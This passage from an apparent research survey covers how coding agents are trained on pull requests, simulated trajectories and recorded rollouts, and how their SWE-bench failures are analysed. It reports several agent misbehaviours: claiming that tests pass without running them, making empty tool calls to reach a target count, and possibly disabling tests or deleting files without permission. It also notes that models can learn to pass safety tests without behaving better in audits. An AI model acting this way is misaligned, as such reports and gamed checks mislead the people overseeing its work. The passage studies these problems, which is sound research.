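| Step or token budget used up | no such category | no such category | 49.2% | unreliable |

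The last column has gaps because the published figures are inconsistent. After SFT, 2.4% of 466 tasks ended without a submission, which is about 11 runs. One run would be about 9% of those, but Li and colleagues list causes with shares as low as 0.5%, so the percentages must come from a different group of runs.

The two studies are also hard to compare. The 32B student's low share of wrong files could reflect its size, but it could equally result from a different judge, different categories or the large number of failures that GPT-5 attributed to not following instructions. An earlier study of SWE-agent found that a language model judge agreed with human labels 87% of the time, though that study used its own categories.

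In the study by Li and colleagues, nearly half of the 4B model's runs ended without a submission before SFT, and almost none did afterwards. Wrong files accounted for about the same share of failed submissions as before, but their share of all tasks doubled, from about 9% to about 18%, because more runs got far enough to submit something. Reducing one kind of failure can therefore make another more common.

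#### Repeated reading

Lauffer and colleagues give a long example of an agent stuck in a loop. The task was to fix a bug in yamllint, a program that checks YAML configuration files. The program ignored a setting when a user wrote it as a list. The 32B student opened `config.py`, the file with the fault, on its fourth call. It then read through `cli.py`, `linter.py` and `config.py` in blocks of 50 lines, went back to `linter.py`, and started on `config.py` again. It introduced each round with nearly the same sentence. After 29 turns, the researchers switched the model to Claude 3.7 Sonnet and kept the history. The new model read two more blocks, wrote a script that reproduced the bug, and fixed it.

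By then the student had twice displayed the lines that needed changing. Another model recovered from the same situation, but the student kept reading and did not test an idea. Covariate shift would produce this behaviour, but so would too little coding skill, if the model didn't recognise the fault when it saw it. We can't distinguish these explanations from one hand-picked run.

A program can detect such loops. To remove them from training data, Lauffer and colleagues look for three identical calls in a row or at least 20 file-reading calls in a row. The yamllint run meets only the second criterion, because its calls always had different line numbers.

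Some repeated reading is due to the limits of an agent's tools. If a tool displays only 100 lines at a time, the agent has to make many calls to read a long file. In another run, on an issue about adding time intervals in database queries, the judge reported that the agent kept reopening the same two files and that some output broke off in the middle of a word. If the scaffold had cut that output, the agent may have reopened the files because it had not seen all of their contents.

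#### Wrong files and unused feedback

An observer can spot a wrong file by comparing the agent's diff with the developers' fix. A difference is only a warning sign, because some bugs have valid fixes in more than one place. Even when the file is wrong, the cause may be a vague issue or a poor search result rather than a habit learned from the training data. GPT-5 saw only the last 20 turns, so it often could not have seen when an agent first settled on the wrong file.

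The category assigned to a failure can also leave out the more interesting part of what went wrong. One agent had to repair a function in xarray, a library for labelled data, that dropped the labels' metadata. It rewrote the same block of code several times, but its test script printed the same empty metadata each time. The judge classified this as "wrong solution". Its explanation adds that the agent never checked whether Python was loading the edited code or a separately installed copy of the library. If it was loading the installed copy, no edit could have had any effect. The agent was receiving feedback but not drawing the obvious conclusion from it, and a model can't practise interpreting feedback on a finished diff. If a second copy was installed, the environment also contributed to the failure.

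#### No submission and full contexts

A missing submission is the easiest symptom to recognise because the trajectory has no submit call, but it has several causes. The 4B model mostly ran out of steps or tokens. Training on a few hundred successful trajectories almost eliminated the problem, which suggests that the model's earlier training data had not taught it how and when to finish a task, rather than that its errors had compounded. The 32B student had already learned to submit, and at least half of its unsubmitted runs ended in loops.

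When an agent's context overflows, the scaffold records the overflow as the reason for stopping, but an observer has to look at what filled the context to find the cause. An agent that has read the same three files five times has a problem with repetition, while one that has read forty relevant files may simply need a larger window. A single command can also fill the context. The instructions for GPT-5 include a warning that a search for all Python files may list thousands of them.

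#### Faults in the scaffold

*Dissecting Model Behavior through Agent Trajectories* (Gupta, Chaturvedi et al., 2026) describes failures that start outside the model. The model may ask to replace one function call, but the scaffold replaces every match. Or the scaffold may shorten a long test report and cut the one failure the model needed to see. In both cases the model continues without knowing what actually happened, and its later steps look like poor reasoning. Before blaming the training data, an observer should compare what the model requested with what the scaffold did, and compare the full output of each command with the part that reached the model.

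The same study offers a way to see when a run goes off course. It compares the agent's changes at each point with a set of fixes that are known to work:

```
D = 1 − (share of the closest correct fix that the agent has reproduced)
```

`D` starts at 1 and reaches 0 when the agent has reproduced a whole fix. An increase means the agent has undone something useful. In the shop example, the correct diff removes one line and adds one. If each line counts equally, the `+ 1` edit lowers `D` to 0.5, because it removes the right line but adds the wrong one, and the second edit lowers it to 0. If `D` had instead returned to 1 after reaching 0.5, the agent would have made part of the fix and then undone it. The measure requires known solutions and can fail to detect a correct fix that resembles none of them. It also doesn't measure progress before the first edit, when an agent is still searching.

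No measure of this kind shows why an agent acted as it did. Zhuo and Liu (2026) make this point about 408 trajectories of a repository-exploring agent in *Projecting the Emerging Mindset of SWE Agent*. A trajectory shows which files the agent read and when it stopped, but not which evidence it relied on or why it thought it had seen enough. "Stuck in a loop" therefore describes an agent's behaviour, and covariate shift is one hypothesis about the cause.

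### Reports of tests that never ran

An agent may end a run by stating that all tests pass when it never ran them. SWE-bench can't detect this, since the score depends only on the diff. Neither of the two failure tables has a category for it. The judges also read only failed runs, so they would miss an agent that invented a test result but still fixed the bug. These studies therefore provide no estimate of how often agents do this.

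In a single run, an observer can easily check the claim by finding the agent's last edit, looking for a test call after it and reading the full output. Suppose the agent in the shop example had stopped after its second edit and reported that all tests passed. The report would have been true, but the agent would have had no evidence for it, because its trajectory would contain only the earlier test run, in which `test_full_pages` failed. In the yamllint run, by contrast, Claude 3.7 Sonnet ran the project's whole test suite before it said that the tests passed.

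Some false reports are mistakes rather than inventions. The agent may have run the tests before a last small edit and assumed that the result still held. It may have run only its own new test, or the scaffold may have cut the failure from the output. These cases need different remedies, so it helps to record them separately.

Gupta and colleagues also report that when a model reasons for too long without using its tools, it begins to assume things about the environment and may skip checks altogether. They don't say how often this happens, and skipping a check is different from falsely claiming to have made one. To address the problem, they told models to aim for a certain number of tool calls. Claude models then interacted more with the environment, but Gemini and Grok models often made empty calls until they reached the number. A high count of tool calls is therefore weak evidence that an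 agent has checked its work.

Static data could plausibly encourage agents to invent results. A pull request may state that all tests pass without including the test run, so a model trained on it learns to make the claim without seeing the evidence. Filtering trajectories for success may add to the problem, because the model then sees far more closing messages that report success than failure. It might then report success whatever its own tests showed. This is an inference from how the training works, and testing it would require comparing models trained with and without honest reports of failure.

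### Whether safety training on chat carries over to tool use

The mismatch may also affect safety. Much of the training that teaches a model to be honest and avoid harm consists of conversations, while an agent working in a repository has a context full of code, tool calls and error messages. If the training affected only how the model behaves in conversations, the model could give sound advice in a chat but, as an agent, disable an inconvenient test or delete files without permission.

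Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic report in *Teaching Claude Why* (2026) that some of this training does carry over to very different situations. They trained older Claude models to advise people who faced ethical dilemmas. The models' misbehaviour then fell to about zero in a test where they had to act in fictional dilemmas themselves. The models also behaved better after training on stories about AI systems that behave well and on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how the model should act and why.

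Training directly on cases that resembled the test was less successful, because it improved the models' scores on that test but not their results in separate audits. A model that does well on a safety test may therefore have learned only to handle that kind of test, just as a student model may do well in the situations its teacher encountered but badly in those it encounters itself.

The experiments show that training on advice can change what a model does when it has to act. We can only infer that the same holds for a coding agent 50 steps into a task. A fictional dilemma presents the model with an ethical question, but in a repository the harmful option may be one command among hundreds, with nothing to mark it as a moral choice. The results also come from older models.

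The opposite claim, that safety training wears off as a run gets longer, is also an inference. It would fit the drift that Lauffer and colleagues measured, but they compared histories of bug-fixing, and neither they nor Li and colleagues looked for harmful actions. Fine-tuning on coding trajectories could also weaken earlier safety training, since such trajectories rarely contain a refusal, but neither study tested this.

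The bound `uTε` suggests why the answer matters even if harmful actions are rare. In ordinary editing, one wrong action takes a few steps to fix, so `u` is small. But if an agent can delete a production database or publish a password, a single action can do damage that no later step will undo.

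## Turning pull requests into step-by-step training examples

*daVinci-Dev* estimates that public repositories hold about 300 million pull requests. By comparison, SWE-rebench, which builds executable environments automatically, had produced about 21,000 working tasks. But a pull request leaves out most of the work between the problem and the solution, as the pagination bug showed. Several groups have tried to rearrange pull requests to resemble an agent's work, or to infer the missing steps.

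### How daVinci-Dev builds an example

*daVinci-Dev* uses two partly overlapping collections of pull requests. The general collection contains 4 million pull requests in many programming languages from the 10,000 most-starred repositories on GitHub. The Python collection contains 6 million from about 740,000 repositories, each with at least five stars.

For each pull request, the pipeline downloads the description, any linked issue, the commits with their diffs, and the changed files. It drops pull requests that came from bots or were never merged. For the Python collection, it also drops those that don't change between one and five Python files, or that change anything else besides documentation. These filters keep 6 million of the 13 million Python pull requests.

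Each training example has to show the code as it was before the developer started. GitHub records a base commit for every pull request, but this may not match the state of the code when the developer opened the pull request. The pipeline therefore takes the files from the parent of the pull request's first commit, which is the last saved state before the developer's changes. Otherwise, an edit could refer to a line that isn't in the files.

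The pipeline treats every file modified in the diffs as relevant and includes its complete contents in the example. The commits follow in their original order, each with its message and then its changes. The Python collection writes these changes as search-and-replace edits, which give the old lines and then the new ones, because many agent scaffolds use this format.

Commit messages often say only "fix" or "update", so in the Python examples the language model Qwen3-235B rewrites them to explain what each commit does. The model also writes a summary of one to four sentences, which goes between the files and the edits, where an agent's reasoning would be.

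Finally, the pipeline discards examples longer than 32,000 tokens; over 90% of the Python pull requests fit within this limit. It also removes every pull request from the repositories in SWE-bench Verified, so that the model can't learn the benchmark's fixes in advance. This leaves 26.7 billion tokens in the general collection and 41.9 billion in the Python collection.

### The pagination bug as a training example

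Suppose a developer fixed the shop's bug in two commits, and both changed only `shop/pagination.py`. The developer committed the `+ 1` version with the message "fix", noticed the problem with full pages, and committed the correct version with the message "fix again". In a slightly simplified form of the Python format, the example would look like this:

```
# Repository Context
Name: example/shop

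# Issue
The last page of search results is missing. I get 11 products
at 5 per page, but the site shows only two pages.

# Pull Request
Fix rounding in page_count

# Relevant Files Found
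## shop/pagination.py
def page_count(total, per_page):
    return total // per_page

# Summary
page_count rounds down and drops a partly filled last page.
This pull request makes it round up.

# Edits
Add a page for leftover products
Edit: shop/pagination.py
Search:   return total // per_page
Replace:  return total // per_page + 1

Avoid an empty page when the products fill every page
Edit: shop/pagination.py
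Search:   return total // per_page + 1
Replace:  return (total + per_page - 1) // per_page
```

The table compares this example with the work that an agent would have to do.

| Part of the work | In the example | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Search for `per_page` | Missing | None |
| Choice of `shop/pagination.py` | File path only | Taken from the fix |
| Contents of the file | Complete | Real |
| Diagnosis | Summary | Text by a model that saw the fix |
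| The `+ 1` edit | Complete | Real, because the developer committed it |
| Failure of `test_full_pages` | Missing | None |
| Reason for the second edit | Commit message | Text by a model that saw the diffs |
| Second edit | Complete | Real |
| Final test run | Missing | None |

If the developer had also committed a test, the example would include the test's code but still no report from running it.

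### The answer is visible too early

The pipeline took the file under "Relevant Files Found" from the fix, not from a search. The training example never mentions `shop/views.py`, which the agent's search had also returned. The model trains on every token, including the file path, so it gets some practice in naming the right file, but it has to predict the path without searching.

The pull request's description makes the training example easier than an agent's real task, because it comes before the files and developers often write it after they have found the cause. In the shop example, the title "Fix rounding in page_count" gives the function and the fault, while an agent would start with only the user's complaint. Qwen3-235B also receives all the diffs when it writes the summary, so it had access to every edit when it generated the reasoning that precedes the first one.

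An experiment with a different kind of help suggests that a student can learn less from an agent that had information the student will lack. In *SWE-Trail*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) gave a coding agent advice based on earlier attempts at the same issues, then trained a student on the resulting trajectories. The student solved 38.4% of SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of long software tasks, while a student trained on trajectories written without advice solved 41.2%. The experiment is not an exact match for showing an agent the fix, because the advice came from earlier attempts and remained visible in the training text.

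One remedy is to add files that don't need a change. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Pull Requests as a Training Signal for Repo-Level Code Editing*, had another model pick files and code regions for each issue and used its wrong choices as distractors. For a distractor file, the correct answer was that it needed no changes. With distractors in the fine-tuning data, the resolve rate on SWE-bench Verified rose from 27.4% to 30.6%. The distractors also made the fine-tuning set about 40% larger, so some of the gain may come from the extra examples.

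### Kimi-Dev's separate exercises

*Kimi-Dev* (Yang, Wang et al., 2025) splits pull requests into separate exercises. In a file-finding exercise, the model receives the issue and a list of the repository's files, and names the files that need changes. In an editing exercise, it receives the issue and the contents of the right files, and writes the edits. Similar pairs of exercises cover tests. For the shop's bug, the model would answer `shop/pagination.py` in one exercise and write the final line in another. It would never see the `+ 1` version, because this format merges all commits into one diff.

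The exercises match Agentless, a method that resolves issues through a fixed series of prompts, with no agent loop. *daVinci-Dev* objects that a model trained this way never practises the skills together. In the editing exercise, for example, the prompt already contains the right file, so the model doesn't have to find it.

Kimi-Dev's training data also includes 20 billion tokens of commits in their original order and 10 billion tokens of simulated agent sessions. In these sessions, a model searches and opens files but can't run code. Some sessions include a wrong file, with inserted text in which the agent realises that the file needs no change. Yang and colleagues used their synthetic data four times, so about 40% of the 150 billion training tokens came from ordered commits and simulated sessions, and about 60% from separate exercises.

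The separate exercises seem to help a model that later works in an agent loop. Yang and colleagues fine-tuned several versions of their model on agent trajectories. The version with their full training, which included reasoning examples and RL on the editing exercises, needed about 100 trajectories to match the best result the base model reached with all 5,016. The version with mid-training alone started behind the fully trained one but had caught up by 200 trajectories.

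They also examined how each version reached its solutions, over three attempts at each of the 500 tasks. The fully trained version had a correct fix before testing its work 605 times, compared with 484 for the base model. Later testing and revision added 113 successes for the fully trained version and 94 for the base model. Most of the improvement therefore came before the agent received any feedback on its fix. One would expect this from training data with many edits and no test results, although the fully trained version had also gone through RL. The split is approximate because a language model decided where each stage of a run ended.

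### What the pull-request data added

*daVinci-Dev* tested its pull-request data with two kinds of supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Weak SFT used a public set of 0.11 billion tokens, mostly trajectories from Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Strong SFT used 18,500 successful trajectories from GLM-4.6, totaling 0.7 billion tokens. The table gives resolve rates on SWE-bench Verified.

| Mid-training data | 72B, weak SFT | 72B, strong SFT | 32B, weak SFT | 32B, strong SFT |
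|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.0% | 56.6% | 34.8% | 53.0% |
| Python collection only | no result | 56.5% | no result | 52.9% |
| General collection, then Python | 46.4% | 58.2% | 39.5% | 54.1% |

With both collections, the 72B model gained 8.4 points under weak SFT but only 1.6 under strong SFT. The 32B model shows the same pattern, probably because good trajectories also teach a model to find files and write edits, so pull requests add less when many trajectories follow. The NVIDIA study by Singhal and colleagues found a similarly small gain from natural data without agent traces. Pull requests also can't fully replace trajectories. According to *daVinci-Dev*, its models could work as agents without fine-tuning only when the mid-training data included real rollouts.

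The result for the Python collection is harder to explain. Under strong SFT, training on it alone made no difference at either size, and the gain appeared only when training on the general collection came first. Yet the Python collection looks more like an agent's work, with search-and-replace edits and text in place of reasoning, and it matches the benchmark's programming language. The general collection uses ordinary diffs, and its published example shows the file contents before the pull request's title. If the rearrangement were the main reason for the gain, the Python collection should have helped by itself.

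The general collection adds 26.7 billion tokens, as well as other languages, developers' comments and code reviews. *daVinci-Dev* attributes most of the benefit to the scale and diversity of the pull-request data. Differences this small may also be partly statistical noise. The Python collection did help considerably when *daVinci-Dev* combined it with real rollouts and skipped the fine-tuning. Testing whether the rearrangement matters would require training on the same pull requests in a plain format, and *daVinci-Dev* reports no such test.

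*daVinci-Dev* nevertheless concludes that keeping files and edits together works better than splitting them. Its comparison with Kimi-Dev offers only limited support for this. After weak SFT, the model with *daVinci-Dev*'s mid-training scored 46.4% and the one with Kimi-Dev's scored about 46.0%, a figure *daVinci-Dev* read off a graph. After strong SFT, the scores were 58.2% and 56.2%, but the Kimi-Dev model had also gone through RL on its own exercises. The advantage in efficiency is clearer, since *daVinci-Dev* needed 68.6 billion tokens and Kimi-Dev about 150 billion. However, the two training mixtures differ in much more than whether they split the pull requests.

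Zhu and colleagues ran a more controlled test of the format. They started with 16.4 million pull requests and kept 2 million in 12 languages. They converted each diff into search-and-replace edits, applied the edits to the old code, and discarded any example that didn't reproduce the new code exactly. They then changed one feature at a time in the Python data, using the same kind of fine-tuning and an Agentless workflow for every version.

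| Edit format | Problem description | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|
| Search and replace | Pull request and linked issue | 27.8% |
| Ordinary diff | Pull request and linked issue | 24.4% |
| Search and replace | Pull request only | 25.7% |

Both features helped. But the model had to write search-and-replace edits during both fine-tuning and the test, so the 3.4-point advantage may come from practising that format and doesn't show that a model benefits from seeing work in progress.

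The data also helped when the model worked as an agent. After fine-tuning on 491 successful trajectories, the model solved 24.7% of SWE-bench Verified with this mid-training and 19.5% without it. The share of runs stuck in a loop stayed about the same, at 24.7% and 23.7%. This fits Kimi-Dev's results, where most of the improvement was in the edits.

### Function calls as a substitute for tool calls

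Ordinary source files may also contain something like an agent's interaction with its environment. In *Function-Aware Fill-in-the-Middle as Mid-Training for Coding Agent Foundation Models*, Wang, Liang and colleagues (2026) argue that a function call resembles a tool call. In both cases, other code computes a result that the next step depends on.

| Part | Function call | Agent's tool call |
|---|---|---|
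| Context | `total = len(products)` | The issue and the history so far |
| Request | `pages = page_count(total, 5)` | `run_tests()` |
| Result from elsewhere | The number of pages | The test report |
| What follows | `for page in range(pages):` | The next edit |

To use this similarity, Wang and colleagues remove the body of a function from a file, and the model learns to write the missing part from the code before and after it. This exercise, called fill-in-the-middle, is common in training code models, but the gaps are usually in random places. Here each gap covers a whole function or a group of two or three connected functions, so the model has to work out what the missing code must do for the surrounding code to work.

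A program chooses the functions. It maps which functions in a file call each other and which belong to the same class, and then gives each function two scores. The complexity score `H` rises with the function's length, the number of branches and the depth of nesting. The inferability score `I` estimates how much the rest of the file reveals about the function, for example through calls to it, type annotations and its description. The two scores combine as follows:

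```
score = H · I / (H + I + ε) · ρ
```

The constant `ε` keeps the denominator above zero, and `ρ` lowers the score of functions that would be too hard even with the context. A function qualifies if its score is at least 0.08. In an example by Wang and colleagues, `H` is 0.40 and `I` is 0.48, which gives a score of about 0.22. The score is low if either `H` or `I` is low, so the method avoids trivial functions and functions that nobody could guess from the context. A one-line function such as `page_count` would have a low complexity score.

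Google's Gemini 3 Flash then writes a line of reasoning and a function body for each gap without seeing the original. A separate Gemini judge compares the result with the original, and the best 400,000 examples go into the training set. The student learns to write the reasoning before the code. The set has 2.6 billion tokens from 968 Python repositories, far fewer than the pull-request collections.

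The table shows results on SWE-bench Verified, with the same agent fine-tuning in each pair.

| Model | Without this mid-training | With it | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 15.0% | 17.8% | 2.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 14B | 26.2% | 29.2% | 3.0 |
| Qwen3 8B | 31.8% | 35.0% | 3.2 |

The gain for the 7B model is the least certain. Wang and colleagues measured its baseline at 15.0% in their own reproduction, but the fine-tuning data's developers had reported 19.0%, which is higher than the 7B model scored even with the new mid-training. The 14B model's result exceeds both the reproduced baseline and the developers' figure of 26.8%.

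In smaller tests on the 7B model, the choice of functions mattered. Random functions raised the score only from 15.0% to 15.3%, while the selected ones raised it to 17.0%. Without the reasoning from Gemini, a stronger model, the selected functions raised it to 16.1%, so that reasoning accounts for some of the gain.

It is less clear whether the analogy explains the improvement. The 14B model gained 9.1 points on the 88 tasks whose fix changes several functions in one file, but only 2.1 points on the 341 tasks that involve a single function. It also did better on two tests of tool use, although the training set contained only Python code. Both results fit the analogy, but the model would also gain on multi-function tasks if it had just become better at seeing how functions depend on each other. The tool-use results may partly reflect the model keeping skills it already had. On one of the tests,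 agent fine-tuning alone lowered the score from 23.2% to 15.8%, and adding the mid-training raised it to 18.2%.

Wang and colleagues also report better recovery from errors. Among runs with at least one error message, the share that ended in a correct fix rose from 24.8% to 28.8%. But about 90% of runs contained an error message, so this share will almost always rise when the model solves more tasks.

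The analogy also has limits that Wang and colleagues partly acknowledge. In fill-in-the-middle training, the model sees the code after the gap, but an agent can't see what will happen after its next action. Source files lack test results, so this training can teach a model how parts of a program fit together, but not how to respond when a test fails.

### Inferring the missing steps

In *Understanding by Reconstruction*, a language model simulates the whole development session, including a main agent that plans the project and sub-agents that work with it. Facts from the repository guide the session and replace some of the outputs the model would otherwise generate. But the simulated agents never actually run, so a failed test in such a session would be the model's prediction.

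*From Patches to Trajectories* (2026) has a teacher model work in a real environment and uses the developers' fix only to guide it. First, a language model works backwards from the fix to list the facts and intermediate results that a developer would need before the fix made sense, along with the tool call that reveals each one. A second model deletes any entry that someone could reach only by knowing the fix. A typical list has 18 entries, and about two thirds of all entries are facts that an agent can learn by reading code.

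For the shop's bug, a short version of the list might look like this:

| Entry | How to establish it | Requires |
|---|---|---|
| A. `page_count` calculates the number of pages | Search for `per_page` | Nothing |
| B. `page_count` rounds down | Read `shop/pagination.py` | A |
| C. An older test expects 2 pages for 10 products | Read the tests for `page_count` | A |
| D. The fix must round up without adding a page to exact cases | Write a plan | B and C |
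| E. The corrected line | Edit the file | D |

The teacher then works on the issue without seeing the fix or the list. At each stage, the method samples several continuations of ten steps. In some of them, it rewrites one step so that it leads towards an entry now within reach, and the teacher carries on from there. Each step receives a score:

```
progress = new entries established / entries within reach
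           (0 if any new entry was out of reach)
```

After the teacher has established A, it can establish entries B and C next. Reading `shop/pagination.py` establishes B and scores 1/2. Writing the corrected line immediately would score 0, because the teacher has not yet found the facts that justify it.

A rewritten step could still reveal the answer, so it can mention only files and functions that have already appeared in an observation, and a judge model must confirm that its reasoning follows from the teacher's observations so far. From the continuations that make enough progress, the method picks the shortest, keeps its first half and repeats the process. It discards the trajectory if the final fix fails the tests.

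A 32B student trained on these trajectories solved 50.4% of SWE-bench Verified, compared with 39.6% when trained on ordinary successful rollouts from the same teacher. Without the check on rewritten steps, the score fell to 43.2%. This is more direct evidence that leaked answers harm a student, and it is relevant to *daVinci-Dev*'s summaries, which have no such check.

Most of the 10.8-point gain came from having more trajectories. With equal numbers, the new trajectories led to 42.4%, an improvement of 2.8 points. Many of the additional trajectories were for tasks that the teacher had failed without help. These made up about 70% of the tasks, and ordinary filtering left no examples for them. Giving the teacher four times as many ordinary attempts did not close the gap.

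In this experiment, the preference for short trajectories did no harm overall, although it could remove mistakes from which a student would learn to recover. When the method instead chose at random among equally good continuations, the score fell to 48.8%.

The method is hard to scale because it needs a working container and usable tests for every task. *From Patches to Trajectories* had about 1,800 such tasks from a set that covers 11 repositories. *daVinci-Dev* could use millions of pull requests because it never ran their code.

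## Running agents in working repositories and replaying their tool calls

A pull request can contain the `+ 1` edit from the shop example, but someone has to run the tests on that version of the code to get the report that `test_full_pages` failed. To collect such observations, developers put a repository in a container, let a capable model work on a task there, and save everything the container returns. If they already have a trajectory but its observations are missing or out of date, they can rerun its recorded tool calls.

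### From a pull request to a working environment

*daVinci-Dev* built its executable environments with SWE-rebench's automated method. Each image contains the repository, its own unit tests, and the software that carries out an agent's edits, shell commands and test runs.

To build an environment from the shop's bug, a builder would start with the merged pull request that fixed `page_count`. The builder checks out the code from before the fix, installs the versions of Python and the libraries the shop needed at the time, and sets aside the developers' new test for 11 products. To check the task, the builder runs the tests once without the fix and once with it, as for SWE-bench. If the new test fails both times, a library may be missing from the container. If it passes both times, it doesn't detect the bug.

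One pair of runs isn't enough if a test gives random results. Suppose another of the shop's tests fails in 10% of runs because it depends on which of two processes finishes first. It will fail before the fix and pass after it in 0.1 × 0.9 = 9% of checks, and in those cases it will look like a test of the pagination bug. If the builder runs each version three times and requires the same result every time, the chance falls to 0.1³ × 0.9³, or about 0.07%. Human reviewers can also miss faulty tests. *daVinci-Dev* found a few test cases in SWE-bench Verified that the developers' own fix could not pass, and repaired them by hand before scoring its models.

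Many repositories never get as far as a test run because, according to *daVinci-Dev*, setup instructions are unclear and resources such as graphics processors are limited. SWE-rebench's public tasks come from 3,468 Python repositories, while *daVinci-Dev*'s Python pull requests come from about 740,000. The difference shows how much narrower the executable data is, but it doesn't give a success rate, because SWE-rebench did not try all of those repositories.

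### Recording the rollouts

*daVinci-Dev* ran the model GLM-4.6 in its containers with the SWE-agent scaffold, up to four times per task. It saved each action with the file contents, search results, error messages or test reports that came back. It then dropped trajectories longer than 128,000 tokens and sorted the rest by whether the final code passed all the tests.

| Final result | Trajectories | Total tokens | Average length |
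|---|---|---|---|
| All tests passed | About 18,500 | 0.7 billion | About 38,000 tokens |
| Some tests failed | About 55,500 | 2.4 billion | About 43,000 tokens |

Three quarters of the trajectories failed, but *daVinci-Dev* kept them for mid-training because they contain real errors and attempts to fix them. It included each successful trajectory three times, which brought the total to about 4.5 billion tokens. Later, it used only the successful trajectories for SFT.

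The number of trajectories can overstate the variety of the successes. With up to four rollouts per task, 18,500 successes could come from 18,500 different tasks or from as few as 4,600. In a failed run, the agent may have edited the wrong file, submitted something like the `+ 1` edit, or hit a fault in the environment. The observations are real in every case, but the label "failed" doesn't distinguish between these causes.

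### What the rollouts added in daVinci-Dev

*daVinci-Dev* trained models on different combinations of rollouts and pull requests. The table gives their resolve rates on SWE-bench Verified. All models that went through SFT were trained on the 18,500 successful rollouts in that stage.

| Mid-training data | SFT | 32B | 72B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rollouts | No | 43.7% | 47.1% |
| Rollouts and Python pull requests | No | 49.9% | 54.8% |
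| None | Yes | 53.0% | 56.6% |
| Python pull requests | Yes | 52.9% | 56.5% |
| Rollouts and Python pull requests | Yes | 53.6% | 57.8% |
| Both pull-request collections | Yes | 54.1% | 58.2% |
| Rollouts and both collections | Yes | 56.1% | 58.5% |

Without SFT, adding the Python pull requests raised the 72B model's score by 7.7 points. *daVinci-Dev* explains this by saying that rollouts teach a model how to interact with an environment, while pull requests supply knowledge and a variety of edits. That is plausible, but the mixture with pull requests also had 46.4 billion tokens, compared with 4.5 billion without them. Some of the gain may come from training on more code, whatever its format.

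The third row weakens the stronger claim that rollouts are insufficient on their own. A 72B model trained only on the successful rollouts, with no pull requests, reached 56.6%. The 47.1% model had trained on the same successful rollouts, so its lower score must come from how the training used them or from the failures it also trained on. Mid-training repeated each success three times and also taught the model to predict the observations, which has its own difficulties. SFT repeated each success five times and taught only the agent's side.

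After SFT, the 32B model scored 0.7 points higher and the 72B model 1.3 points higher if rollouts had been added to the Python pull requests. *daVinci-Dev* takes this as evidence that a model learns more about its environment when it is trained on trajectories early. But SFT reused the successful rollouts, so these models had trained on each one eight times instead of five. They had also trained on the failed rollouts, which SFT left out. The comparison doesn't separate the effects of the extra repetition, the failed rollouts and the earlier timing.

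### NVIDIA's mixture

Singhal and colleagues used far more data from more varied sources in their October 2026 study. The table shows the mixture for their longest run, which used 500 billion tokens.

| Source | Unique tokens | Share of training |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests and issues | 216.9 billion | 40.8% |
| Whole repositories | 104.1 billion | 20.0% |
| Earlier pretraining text | About 2 trillion | 20.0% |
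| Agent trajectories | 39.4 billion | 10.0% |
| Long-context data | 67.4 billion | 5.0% |
| Diffs and file histories | 16.0 billion | 3.0% |
| Build and system logs | 6.5 billion | 1.2% |

The earlier pretraining text, which Singhal and colleagues call "replay", helps the model keep its general abilities. This is unrelated to replaying tool calls. For the whole repositories, they mostly required that at least 20% of the code files import another file, and they placed connected files near each other. The model therefore has to predict code that depends on other files, sometimes tens of thousands of tokens earlier.

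Each file history begins with one version of a file, lists the commits that changed it and ends with the final version. To see whether the histories were useful, Singhal and colleagues gave models a file's full commit history and asked for its final contents. After 10 billion tokens of training without diff data, a model reproduced 1.3% of the files exactly. When diff data made up half of the training, it reproduced 29.8%. An agent that has made several edits needs a similar skill, but scores of this kind did not reliably predict how well a model performed after SFT.

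The trajectories include about 500,000 different requests and 30 million tool calls, from more than ten scaffolds. Many involve web search, terminal use or general tool use rather than repository work. In an early snapshot, only about a third had more than 20 model turns. Singhal and colleagues reserved their best trajectories for SFT and used the rest, including some from older teacher models, for mid-training. *daVinci-Dev*, by contrast, used the same trajectories at both stages.

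They compared training with and without trajectories on a 30-billion-parameter model, using 100 billion tokens of mid-training followed by identical SFT. They tested on SWE-bench Verified, SWE-bench Multilingual (several programming languages) and Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks).

| Mid-training | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Multilingual | Terminal-Bench 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.7% | 55.9% | 22.9% |
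| Natural data only | 60.5% | 57.1% | 18.5% |
| Natural data and trajectories | 63.5% | 59.6% | 25.1% |

Trajectories made up about a tenth of the full mixture, yet they account for most of the gain. Singhal and colleagues warn that differences of one or two points between single runs like these may be noise. The 0.8-point gain from natural data on SWE-bench Verified could therefore be noise, but the further 3.0 points from trajectories are less likely to be. Terminal-Bench has only 89 tasks, so the drop to 18.5% is hard to interpret. The trajectories made a larger difference in less favourable scaffolds. Averaged over six scaffolds, the three versions solved 48.1%, 49.9% and 59.8% of SWE-bench Verified.

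Singhal and colleagues did not test whether the same tokens would have helped as much in a longer SFT stage. They report that SFT was already close to saturation, which makes an equal benefit less likely, but adding the trajectories may still matter more than when they were added.

The full mixture continued to help in longer runs. After 500 billion tokens and SFT, a version of the model with a longer context window solved 62.8% of SWE-bench Multilingual, compared with 55.8% without mid-training. It overfilled its context in 0.6% of SWE-bench Pro rollouts, down from 4.1%. A larger model's score on DeepSWE, a benchmark of long tasks, rose from 11.7% to 15.7%, but its scores on SWE-bench Multilingual and SWE-bench Pro fell slightly. These runs didn't test the mixture without trajectories, so it is unclear which part of it was responsible.

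### Why the two studies weigh the sources differently

*daVinci-Dev* concludes that the scale and diversity of its pull-request data matter most, while Singhal and colleagues conclude that trajectories provide most of the gain. Their results conflict less than their conclusions do. The table shows the change on SWE-bench Verified, in percentage points, with SFT in every case.

| Model | Natural data alone | Adding trajectories |
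|---|---|---|
| *daVinci-Dev*, 32B | +1.1 | +2.0 |
| *daVinci-Dev*, 72B | +1.6 | +0.3 |
| Singhal and colleagues, 30B | +0.8 | +3.0 |

Natural data added between 0.8 and 1.6 points to all three models. Trajectories added more than that to all but *daVinci-Dev*'s 72B model. The evidence for pull requests comes largely from that model and from the tests without SFT, where pull requests added 7.7 points. Without SFT, a model must get all its extra coding skill from mid-training, so pull requests can add more.

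The trajectories also differed in ways that should make those in the NVIDIA study add more. They were new to the model, came from many scaffolds and supplied roughly twice as many tokens as those in *daVinci-Dev*, which came from one teacher in one scaffold. The SFT stage in *daVinci-Dev* also covered the successful trajectories again.

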